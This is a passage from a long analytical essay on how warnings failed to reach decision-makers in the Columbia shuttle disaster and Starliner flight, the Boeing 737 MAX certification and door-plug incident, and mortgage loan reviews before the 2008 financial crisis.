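| January 22 (two) | A safety manager raises the images with two safety officials. One has heard that the strike is within past experience. The other, NASA's most senior safety official, defers to the shuttle managers. |
| January 23 | Barbara Conte, who works in mission operations, offers to pursue a request. Rocha declines because he expects the managers to refuse. |
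| January 29 | A senior headquarters official accepts a military offer of images, but only at low priority. Nobody takes any. |

This list was drawn up after the disaster, so hindsight may have shaped it, and the item about Brown's film rests on the board's inference that he had shot more than he sent. Still, from January 22 on, people with some power to get the pictures repeatedly deferred to shuttle managers, who had decided without consulting the engineers doing the analysis.

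### What Crater could and could not show

While the requests were failing, the engineers worked without the requested images. Over the weekend, Boeing analysts had estimated the foam's size and speed from film, and their estimates later proved very accurate. To estimate the damage, one of them used Crater, a formula for how deep debris will dig into the heat-resistant tiles that covered the shuttle's underside.

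The test data behind Crater came from pieces of about three cubic inches, a little larger than a golf ball. The team's larger estimate for the foam was 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as much, though the board later put the ratio at 400. The engineer who ran the formula had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. Boeing had just moved this work from California to Houston, and NASA's risk assessment had predicted that the move would temporarily increase the danger to flights. Nobody consulted the more experienced engineers in California.

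Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminum skin to the heat of re-entry. The team did not believe the prediction because the formula had overstated the damage in tests with small projectiles and did not account for the much stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were correct, but a formula that overstates damage from small projectiles may not do so for something the size of a picnic cooler.

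For the panels on the wing's front edge, the team used a similar formula based on 1984 tests with ice, which predicted that ice would break through at any impact angle above 15 degrees. Only one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that this impact would do no serious harm. Some of them were uncomfortable with that judgment, but the team did no further analysis of the panels, where the foam had in fact struck.

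The Columbia engineers were worried, but they had also explained away two alarming results before any manager heard about them, so the common account of worried engineers and complacent managers is incomplete.

### From forty minutes to three

At 7 a.m. on Friday, January 24, the team presented its findings to Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The presenters had shortened their briefing to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit, and that they were using Crater far outside the range of data it was based on. They concluded that their analysis did not show a safety problem.

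One of the slides they used became famous. It was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which most readers would take to mean that the real damage was probably less than the estimate. In a critique that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted, Edward Tufte, a Yale professor who studies the presentation of information, pointed out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models and not to the predicted damage.

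The slide had 11 short sentences below its title, arranged in six levels of headings and bullet points. The last sentence undermined the title by giving the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. Tufte suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better headline. He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", whose meanings ranged from a barely relevant test result to damage that would kill everyone on board.

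He was right about the slide, but it explains less than its fame suggests. When Ham's team met at 8 a.m., McCormack gave an oral summary without the slides, though they also went around by e-mail and some managers may have seen them that way. The debris was the third topic of the meeting, and the team discussed it for about three minutes.

The transcript shows that the conclusion became firmer as they talked. McCormack reported possible "significant tile damage" but no sign that heat would burn through the wing, and said there was "a lot of uncertainty in all this". Ham replied, "No burn through, means no catastrophic damage", and asked whether the other damage would only mean replacing a tile. He agreed. When he said a whole tile might be missing, she asked if that would be "a turnaround issue only", meaning a repair between flights, and he agreed again. Someone listening by phone complained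 that they couldn't hear the tile expert, so Ham repeated the main points and asked for questions.

Nobody at the meeting brought up the request for images. The engineers had considered adding a slide about it but dropped the idea, so Ham could not learn from the meeting that they still wanted images. The official minutes, which she signed, did not mention the debris.

That Sunday Rocha wrote to McCormack and others that Ham had probably come away thinking the analysis was complete, when one serious case was still open. McCormack corrected this at the next meeting. By then the team had found that the last case also posed no threat to safety, and Rocha had accepted the result. Ham was therefore correctly informed of the team's conclusion, but she heard very little about how weak the grounds for it were and did not ask.

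### Who had to prove what

A United Space Alliance manager had told Madera that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked members of her team what that meant, most of them shrugged. The team needed images to estimate the damage properly, but it had to show that the damage was serious before it could get them. One manager's deputy advised waiting for the analysis before asking for images.

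Before a launch, NASA required engineers to show that the shuttle was safe, so an unanswered question was a reason not to fly. Once Columbia was in orbit, NASA took unanswered questions to mean that there was no problem. The board wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof" and imagined a manager saying instead, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed."

The managers' view had some merit. Before launch, the safe choice is to keep the shuttle on the ground, but a shuttle in orbit has to come down eventually, and if nobody can repair it, a photograph of the damage changes nothing. Ham reasoned this way, saying "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it", according to notes that investigators obtained. She also worried that turning the shuttle for the cameras would interrupt its experiments.

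Her argument depends on the claim that nothing could be done, which the managers had not tested. After the accident, the board described a rescue and repair scenario that might have brought the crew home. Managers also said that earlier images had been poor, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the clearance to know what the military could now photograph. Asking for new images would have taken little effort by comparison. However, CBS News reported during the investigation that the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, thought it unclear whether even the best spy satellites would have detected the damage.

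Members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators that another reason they did not press harder was that they expected ridicule from colleagues and managers. Laboratory experiments have also found that people are reluctant to pass on bad news.

### How foam strikes became normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of an earlier shuttle, Challenger, in 1986. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept a departure from the design or the rules because it has so far done no harm. In Challenger's case, the departure was hot gas eroding the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The board found the same pattern in NASA's treatment of foam.

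The original specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. The tiles were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. Yet on the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said that if they had known this beforehand, they would have had trouble clearing the flight. But Columbia had landed safely, and so did later flights. In 1992 a piece of bipod foam measuring about 26 by 10 inches came off and caused the largest area of tile damage in the program's history. One NASA office called this an "accepted flight risk", and another wrote that it was not a safety issue. Tile repair had become a routine part of preparing a shuttle to fly again.

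NASA had a last chance to reconsider the foam losses in October 2002, three months before Columbia's final launch, when bipod foam from the shuttle Atlantis hit one of its boosters. The photo analysts recommended classifying this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have forced NASA to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had classified every earlier bipod loss it knew about this way. According to the board, the shuttle program's managers this time only asked the tank's engineers to find the cause. They then let the deadline slip until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's. Classifying the loss as an anomaly would have threatened the schedule for building the International Space Station.

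At the readiness review for the first of those flights, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. That record was weak evidence that foam was safe, because even if every flight had carried a 1-in-100 chance of fatal foam damage, the program would have had about one chance in three of completing 112 flights without such damage.

NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam on the next flight. It counted only the flights since the previous known loss, which left out three losses already on file. The board later found seven losses from the left ramp in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one in ten. Managers could not have known that rate in 2002, because it includes Columbia and two losses that nobody had noticed at the time, but they could have noticed the three losses left out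 of the estimate.

On January 21, with Columbia in orbit, Ham reread the argument from that review and e-mailed her boss that it "was lousy then and still is". She saw that the reasoning was bad, so she is not a simple example of normalization. But the board concluded that she was thinking mainly about the next mission, which NASA might have to delay and whose launch she was due to help manage.

Vaughan's other idea, structural secrecy, is that facts can fail to reach the people who need them even when no one hides anything. The ordinary division of work, the rules about what counts as reportable and the habit of summarizing are enough to cause this. The board described something very similar when it wrote that information gets "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy. Because managers had not classed the October strike as an anomaly, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's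 readiness review, and nobody did. NASA's problem-tracking database included only strikes that managers had declared anomalies, so anyone who searched it for a trend would have found too few.

Distance also kept information from the managers. In the last week of the flight, an engineer at NASA's Langley center in Virginia worried that heat might burn through into the wheel well during re-entry and make the landing dangerous. He arranged after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tires. He sent the favorable results to a wide group of engineers and the most unfavorable ones to only a few. None of his concerns reached Ham's team.

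NASA had handled a similar strike better in 1988. Film showed debris hitting the shuttle Atlantis, and on the second day of the flight mission control told the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. Atlantis came back with 707 marks and one missing tile, and its commander thought that only a thick aluminum plate under the gap had prevented a burn-through. Columbia was not carrying a robot arm in 2003, so its crew could not have inspected the damage the same way.

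### The reforms, and Starliner

CBS News reported that the government's imagery agency agreed in March 2003 to photograph shuttles in orbit regularly. Engineers would then no longer have to prove a need for the pictures.

The board also recommended creating an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs. Only this authority would be able to waive technical requirements, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA later appointed technical authorities, who are senior engineering, safety and medical staff. They can take an objection up a separate line of management from the program they are checking.

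NASA had a "lessons learned" database meant to preserve what it learned from its mistakes. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the database a year before the accident and noted in *NASA* (2002) that the agency required managers to review it on an ongoing basis. But only 23% of the managers GAO surveyed had ever entered anything, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). That figure doesn't show how many read it, but managers also complained that it was hard to search and gave them few useful lessons. The accident board found that senior safety managers did not use it when making decisions. In 2012, nine years after the accident, the NASA Office of Inspector General reported that managers were still not using it and called its value "diminishing and questionable".

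The technical authorities faced a hard test in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule could not dock until controllers recovered four of them. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the astronauts should come home in it.

An independent team interviewed 66 people about the Starliner flight, and NASA published the team's report in February 2026. A long extract appears in Roberto (2026), *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, by a management scholar who had also studied Columbia. Managers at NASA and Boeing had made clear early on that they wanted to bring the crew back in Starliner. The technical authorities felt that the program "undervalued or ignored" their input, and the impression that leaders had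 already decided led to "organizational silence". One interviewee remembered people saying, "Why bother?" Some interviewees connected this to managers who had worked on the shuttle, where accepting the risk had often been the only way to get a crew home.

The burden of proof had also shifted again. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that some of those interviewed felt NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed test flights. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), NASA's administrator wrote that investigators of those flights had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a failure as an "unexplained anomaly". In its own statement, NASA admitted that its wish to have two companies able to fly astronauts had influenced engineering decisions.

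The result was much better than in 2003, however. People outside the program forced further analysis before the decision, and NASA brought Starliner back empty. During the descent a thruster on the crew capsule failed, and the loss of one more would have killed anyone aboard. The astronauts returned in another company's spacecraft in March 2025. The interviews took place after all this was known, which may have made people remember their doubts as stronger than they were. Even so, unlike Rocha, the objectors had a separate line of management to turn to and a second spacecraft to suggest.

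A member of NASA's safety advisory panel said it would have been far clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew came home if the agency had formally declared a mishap or a close call soon after Starliner docked. NASA declared the mishap in February 2026, about 20 months after the docking.

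## The Boeing 737 MAX: a test result that stayed in internal documents

Unlike the Columbia engineers, who never got the photograph they wanted, Boeing engineers had relevant evidence in November 2012, almost six years before the first 737 MAX crash. One of the company's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a flight simulator to deal with a fault that Boeing assumed airline pilots would handle in about four.

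On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Most of this section comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and argue a case against both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but they quote Boeing's own e-mails and records at length.

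### What MCAS did

The MAX was an update of a 1960s airliner, with larger engines mounted in a different position. The engines made the plane less stable in certain conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate.

A plane can stall, or lose lift, if its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. A sensor on each side of the MAX's nose measured this "angle of attack". When the angle was too steep, MCAS pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small adjustable wing at the tail.

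MCAS used only one of the two sensors on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the plane was flying normally, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it. It activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. Two cockpit switches cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and pilots already knew the procedure for a "runaway" stabilizer. But the bad sensor also set off several alarms at once, and most MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed.

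The same Lion Air plane had developed the same fault a day earlier. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit worked out the problem and told the crew to use the two switches, and they landed safely. The captain's entry in the maintenance log listed the warnings he had seen but did not mention the stabilizer's movements or the switches, so the next crew took off without information that might have saved them.

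### Ten seconds

On November 1, 2012, a Boeing engineer e-mailed two test pilots about recent simulator sessions in which MCAS had wrongly activated during a tightening turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, had reacted in about four seconds. The other had taken more than 10 seconds to reach the cutoff switches and had found the condition "catastrophic".

"Catastrophic" is the formal grade the FAA uses for failures that are expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the plane. The engineer asked whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots respond fast enough to justify the lower grade, "hazardous", or whether Boeing should assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Under FAA guidance, no single failed part should be able to cause a catastrophic condition, so the higher grade would have made it hard to defend a system that relied on one sensor.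 Boeing settled on "hazardous".

One slow reaction among two pilots cannot show how often airline crews would fail, but it was a good reason to test more pilots, especially since the four-second figure was poorly supported. An international review by aviation authorities later found no studies behind the FAA's guidance on reaction times. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included all the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off. The slow pilot had therefore faced an easier task than the crews in the two crashes.

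Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* points out that the e-mail shows Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption before the accidents. The company had presented slow pilot reactions as a lesson of the accidents, but its engineers had recorded the test result seven times before the first accident, once in the e-mail and then in six "coordination sheets", internal documents that set out the requirements for MCAS.

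| Date | Record | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2012 | E-mail | MCAS is still an early design. |
| July 8, 2015 | First sheet | The MAX has not yet flown. |
| October 19, 2015 | Second sheet | Two months later, an engineer questions the use of a single sensor. |
| March 30, 2016 | Third sheet | Managers approve a more powerful MCAS the same day. |
| July 5, 2016 | Fourth sheet | Two weeks earlier, a meeting has decided that bad sensor readings require no redesign. |
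| December 20, 2017 | Fifth sheet | Airlines have been flying the MAX for seven months. |
| June 11, 2018 | Sixth sheet | The Lion Air crash is less than five months away. |

The wording hardly changed from one sheet to the next. Each gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and noted that a reaction of more than 10 seconds had made the failure catastrophic. The overall grade remained "hazardous", provided that pilots were trained to recognize the problem and worked as a team. Anyone who read a sheet to the end could find the catastrophic result, but it was presented as background to a settled grade, and nobody had to respond to it.

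### The people who could have told the FAA

The FAA lets manufacturers do much of the work of certifying their own planes. At Boeing, employees called "authorized representatives" do this work on the FAA's behalf. This makes some sense because the people who know a design best usually work for the company that made it. But it also means the FAA relies on employees to warn it about problems when doing so may cost their employer money.

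At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of the coordination sheets. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA about the ten-second result, and Boeing found no record of having shared the sheets. No rule required Boeing to share them. The representatives also had reasons to be careful about speaking up. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

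The FAA could have reviewed MCAS itself, but it delegated much of its review to Boeing as certification went on. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. It initially kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted the first and handed final approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the second because of errors, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. Two months later it certified the plane. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA's certification engineers first reviewed MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash.

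The result did not reach the top of Boeing's own program either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that he first heard of it while preparing for their interview in May 2020. He had approved a major change to MCAS without knowing that the system relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a pilot had responded slowly in the simulator. He said he had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom reported directly to him. He also said he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. That was true, but it did not address the simulator result, which concerned whether a pilot would intervene in time.

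### A stronger system with the old assessments

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds and unusual maneuvers, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing responded by letting MCAS work at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the head of the MAX program, approved the change on March 30, 2016.

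A safety finding applies to the design tested and may not hold after the design changes. Boeing finished its analysis of single and multiple failures before the redesign and did not repeat it. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, the company said that no re-evaluation had been required. Its table of hazards still gave the old limits for MCAS. The 2012 simulator session predated the new low-speed role and so could not have tested it, but the coordination sheet dated March 30 repeated the session's result beside the new 2.5-degree limit.

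About three hours after the approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, e-mailed an FAA official to ask that MCAS be removed from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. According to Courthouse News, FAA staff involved in flight tests did know, but the certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training said they did not.

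The two decisions together undermined the "hazardous" grade. Boeing had based that grade on the assumption that trained pilots would recognize the fault quickly, but the pilots' manual would not mention the system that could cause it.

Some engineers asked the right questions. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot trying to adjust the stabilizer, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue and was told that it probably was not, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

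Participants in a June 22 meeting decided that bad sensor readings required no redesign, because other systems would also react and the effect of MCAS was "small in comparison". Boeing later said a group of technical experts and pilots had concluded that crews could manage the fault with well-known techniques. The engineers had therefore received answers to their questions, some in writing, but nobody had checked those answers by feeding the redesigned MCAS a false reading with all the resulting alarms.

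### Fifteen crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to deal with a runaway stabilizer. The order did not name MCAS, although a draft had. On December 3, 2018, FAA staff completed a statistical estimate of the remaining risk. According to FlightGlobal, the estimate was up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the flaw. The committee puts the expected deaths at more than 2,900. These figures already accounted for the reminder to pilots.

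The staff presented the estimate to a review board in the FAA's Seattle office on December 11. The FAA had already decided that MCAS needed a redesign and expected Boeing to finish it by July 2019. In the meantime, it let the MAX keep flying. Boeing delivered almost 150 more planes between the two crashes, bringing the MAX fleet to 387.

The estimate of 15 crashes covered 4,800 planes over about 30 years. If the crashes are spread evenly over all that flying, a fleet of 387 planes had roughly a 2% chance of a crash in the seven months before the expected fix. Some regulators might accept that risk for a short time, though it is high for a modern airliner and accepting it looks reckless now.

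The calculation's weak point was its assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If the true figure had been one in ten, the chance would have been about 20% by the same rough calculation. The FAA's staff did not have Boeing's simulator result, which could have made them question their figure. But they knew that one Lion Air crew had lost control and that the crew before it had needed a third pilot's help.

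It is unclear how far up the estimate went within the FAA. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff a year later that he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known of it. In February 2019 Bahrami and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

That month the FAA's Boeing office also drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS, and found no violations. Managers still had the draft when the Ethiopian plane crashed, and an FAA employee opened and printed it the next day. The FAA then said it had no data to justify grounding the MAX, much as shuttle managers had wanted proof of damage before asking for pictures. China, Britain, Australia and others had already grounded the plane, and the FAA did so on March 13.

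The Transportation Department's inspector general later examined the FAA's response and found it broadly consistent with the agency's procedures, according to HSToday, a security news site. But those procedures were out of date. Airlinerwatch (2023) reports that the FAA had not changed its guidance on assessing risk after accidents for more than a decade, and that it lacked numerical data on human factors, meaning how people behave when using equipment.

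### Concealment or fragmentation?

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In September 2020 it told the committee that its employees had described MCAS to the FAA by name, as a new system, many times over several years. It also said it had repeatedly told regulators about the wider speed range, and that FAA staff had watched the new version work during test flights. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA some of this information. According to CBS News, Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about reaction times were wrong.

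Several reviewers put more weight on fragmentation. The international review found that information about MCAS had gone to "disconnected groups" at the FAA, so nobody could easily see what the whole system did. According to HSToday, the inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weak guidance had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. The committee's two senior Republicans, quoted in the trade publication AJOT, also said that the process had been followed and blamed assumptions that needed to be re-examined.

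Written evidence suggests Boeing had a motive to say less about MCAS. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, "Speed Trim", and to keep using the name MCAS internally. They warned in their notes that presenting it as new could have a "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative approved the plan. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

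The strongest evidence that Boeing withheld information concerns a different feature, an alert that was supposed to warn pilots when the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert did not work on most of the fleet (more than 80%, by the committee's count). An authorized representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and the FAA and the airlines learned of the fault only after the Lion Air crash.

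In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a federal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements staff about the wider range of MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Forkner, of fraud in 2022, so Boeing's admission does not prove his guilt.

Concealment therefore explains much of how Boeing described MCAS and handled the broken alert, but it explains less about the ten-second result. No document shows anyone deciding to keep that result from the FAA, and the two most senior managers on the program said they did not know about it either. A company with no wish to deceive could have failed to pass the result on in the same way, if its engineers copied it from sheet to sheet and none of them was responsible for asking who else needed it.

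### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. If a system can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command, the manufacturer must now tell the FAA how the system works and how it might fail. Manufacturers must also report new information or design changes that would materially alter what they have submitted. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The law also made it illegal to interfere with authorized representatives. The inspector general added 14 recommendations in February 2021, and The Columbian reports that the FAA accepted them all.

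These rules address the ten-second result quite directly. It was less certain that employees would use the new protections, and the law set up an expert panel to examine the safety culture of manufacturers with delegated powers. The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024. Boeing had by then created a reporting program called Speak Up, but the panel found that employees did not understand which of the company's several reporting systems to use, or when. Some doubted that the systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had also reorganized the management of its authorized representatives, which reduced the opportunities to pressure them, but the panel thought managers could still punish them through pay or layoff rankings.

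On January 5, 2024, a month before the panel reported, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug covers an unused exit. Nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so others could repair rivets. Nobody had made the required record of its removal, so no inspector knew to check that the bolts were back.

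Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the Renton factory, warned its general manager in June 2018 that schedule pressure was damaging quality. He wrote that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane. When they met five weeks later, Pierson suggested halting production, as the military would. By his account, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organization.

In June 2025 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. It also faulted the FAA, whose inspections and audits had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with the same procedure.

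## The 2008 financial crisis: loan reviews that were bought and not used

Boeing's rules did not require anyone to respond to the ten-second result. American banks in 2006 had hired an outside company to check the mortgages they were buying for faults. The company sent the banks its findings daily, but they still bought many of the faulty mortgages.

*All In*, a chapter of the report that Congress ordered from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, gives the fullest account. The Commission's four Republican appointees dissented from the report's conclusions about what caused the crisis when it was published in January 2011.

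### How a mortgage became a security

In 2006, lenders often sold home loans soon after making them. The buyer was usually a bank, which pooled thousands of loans and sold investors the right to the borrowers' monthly payments, a process called securitization.

The bank divided the claims on each pool into layers. Investors in the top layer got their money first, and those at the bottom took the first losses in return for higher interest. Rating agencies, which grade how safe a debt is, gave the top layers their best grade, AAA. Banks also bundled lower layers from many pools into new securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which had AAA layers of their own. Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive until November 2007, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that securitization "could be seen as a factory line".

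The layers protected investors at the top as long as few borrowers defaulted. Default estimates relied on data about each loan, such as the borrower's income and the value of the house, but the rating agencies did not check that data. If a lender had recorded false incomes for a quarter of a pool, every layer was riskier than its grade suggested. The lender had less reason to care because it had already been paid.

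That left two safeguards. The bank was supposed to review the loans before buying them, and then to tell investors what they were getting.

### What Clayton found

Clayton Holdings did much of this reviewing. A bank chose a sample of the pool, usually about 10%, and Clayton's underwriters compared each loan file with the lender's rules and any stricter ones the bank had added. They graded a loan 1 if it met the rules, 2 if it broke a rule but had some compensating strength, such as a borrower with large savings, and 3 if it broke the rules without enough to compensate.

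From January 2006 through June 2007, Clayton reviewed 911,039 loans, a count HuffPost took from company documents. It gave 54% of them a 1, 18% a 2, and 28%, or about 255,000 loans, a failing grade of 3. The banks waived 39% of the failures, accepting roughly 100,000 of these loans anyway, or 11% of all those reviewed.

A loan could fail review over a minor breach. In *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (2010), Clayton's senior vice president said that some breaches were severe, such as a valuation that no appraisal supported, while others were mild, such as a credit score of 640 where the lender asked for 650. Waiver rates are also hard to compare between banks. Deutsche Bank waived 50% of its failures and Goldman Sachs 29%, but Deutsche Bank had given Clayton stricter rules and often would not let it give a loan a grade of 2. More of Deutsche Bank's loans therefore failed at first, and the bank then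 reviewed them again itself.

The loans that Clayton never saw were a bigger problem than the waivers. Suppose a bank is considering 1,000 loans and has Clayton check 100 at random. At the average rates, 28 fail, and the bank waives 11 and sends back 17. It buys the other 983. About 252 of the 900 unchecked loans have similar faults, so 263 of the loans it buys, or 27%, break the rules. The figure would have been 28% with no review, and still 26% if the bank had waived nothing.

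Beal testified in September 2010 alongside Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president (transcript in Mehta, 2010, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*). Both agreed with the Commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, that the banks had done nothing about the unsampled loans, although Beal had said earlier that she had no information on this. Angelides estimated that 2.3 million of the nine million loans in the pools would have failed review. He assumed that the sampled loans were typical, but some banks had asked for reviews of the loans most likely to be faulty, which would make his estimate too high.

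Lenders could also offer rejected loans again. Fremont Investment & Loan, a California lender, kept putting a rejected loan into new pools until buyers had rejected it three times. If buyers sampled one loan in ten at random, the loan had a 90% chance of going unreviewed in the next pool.

### A bargaining tool

The banks mainly used Clayton's findings to get a better price. After Clayton finished its review, the bank and the seller held a call to settle which of the loans that had failed the review the bank would buy and what it would pay. Johnson told the Commission that Clayton was used "to basically help negotiate the purchase price".

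The bank received a discount for the faults, then sold the loans to investors without disclosing Clayton's findings. Prospectuses typically said that "a substantial number" of the loans might be exceptions to the lender's rules. They did not say how many loans had failed review or how few had been checked. Johnson had looked through many prospectuses and found none of Clayton's results. The banks owned the reports, and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what issuers must tell investors, did not review the documents describing each offering.

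Clayton also offered its data to the three main rating agencies. Johnson's team met S&P and Fitch in 2006 and Moody's in 2007. By his account, all three said the information would be wonderful to have, but none adopted it. He thought an agency using it would have lost business, because banks would have gone to a more lenient one. His other, more innocent reason was that Clayton worked only on securities from firms that bought their loans from other lenders, about a fifth of the market.

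Two weeks after the hearing, Clayton told the Commission that Johnson's claims were "inaccurate", according to HuffPost. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010) reports that the company also complained that analysts had misinterpreted its reports. The account of the rating agencies therefore depends largely on Johnson, but the data on grades and waivers come from Clayton's own records. Beal described those records as raw data from an early version of the company's reporting system.

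Clayton could not produce the combined figures until 2007. Before then, each bank could see the failures in its own samples, but not that its competitors were getting similar results. Even so, each bank disregarded the warning it had received about its own loans and did not pass it on to the investors who would bear the risk.

### Richard Bowen's 95 percent

Citigroup also had its own staff check loans. Richard Bowen oversaw more than 220 underwriters and some $90 billion a year in mortgages that Citigroup bought from other lenders. *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* (Bowen, 2010) is his detailed account to the Commission, which he wrote from memory and without recent access to Citigroup's documents.

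Citigroup spent about $50 billion a year on prime loans, which are made to borrowers with good credit. It bought these loans without checking them first and sold most of them, largely to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages. Citigroup guaranteed that the loans met its own rules, so buyers could make it take back any that did not. Bowen's staff checked a small sample after purchase. At least 95% of the sampled loans were supposed to pass, and the monthly reports showed that they did.

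In mid-2006 Bowen found out that the 95% figure in the reports combined the checkers' two passing decisions. "Agree" meant that the loan met the rules. "Agree contingent" meant that it would meet them if documents missing from the file turned out to confirm what the lender had claimed.

| Checkers' decision | Share of sampled loans, mid-2006 | Share at least 30 days behind on payments, October 2007 |
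|---|---|---|
| Agree | 40% | 5.7% |
| Agree contingent | 55% | 9.4% |
| Disagree | 5% | 13.4% |

By Citigroup's own standards, 60% of the loans were defective, but the summary reported a 95% pass rate. Bowen says the defect rate rose above 80% during 2007.

Managers told Bowen that a missing document was only a "technical exception". The right-hand column, which covers loans bought and sold from January 2006 on, supports him because borrowers with incomplete files fell behind considerably more often. But more than 90% of them had not fallen a month behind, so a defect rate of 60% or 80% did not mean that most borrowers would default.

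Citigroup had a different process for subprime loans, which are made to borrowers with weaker credit, and Bowen's underwriters checked those loans before Citigroup bought them. He testified that in 2006 a risk officer started changing the underwriters' rejections to approvals. In one pool of more than $300 million, they rejected 716 loans and the officer approved 260 of those. Citigroup's policy was to buy a pool only if at least 90% of the sampled loans passed, but Bowen says it bought other pools with pass rates of 70% and 72%.

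The Commission's report repeats Bowen's account of the reversals and the defects as his testimony. It also notes that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac later made Citigroup buy back loans that broke their standards, which supports the part about prime loans. Other claims rest on Bowen's word alone:

- Control staff had a colleague lower the priority of two risks in a tracking system. Internal auditors examined every risk with the highest priority.
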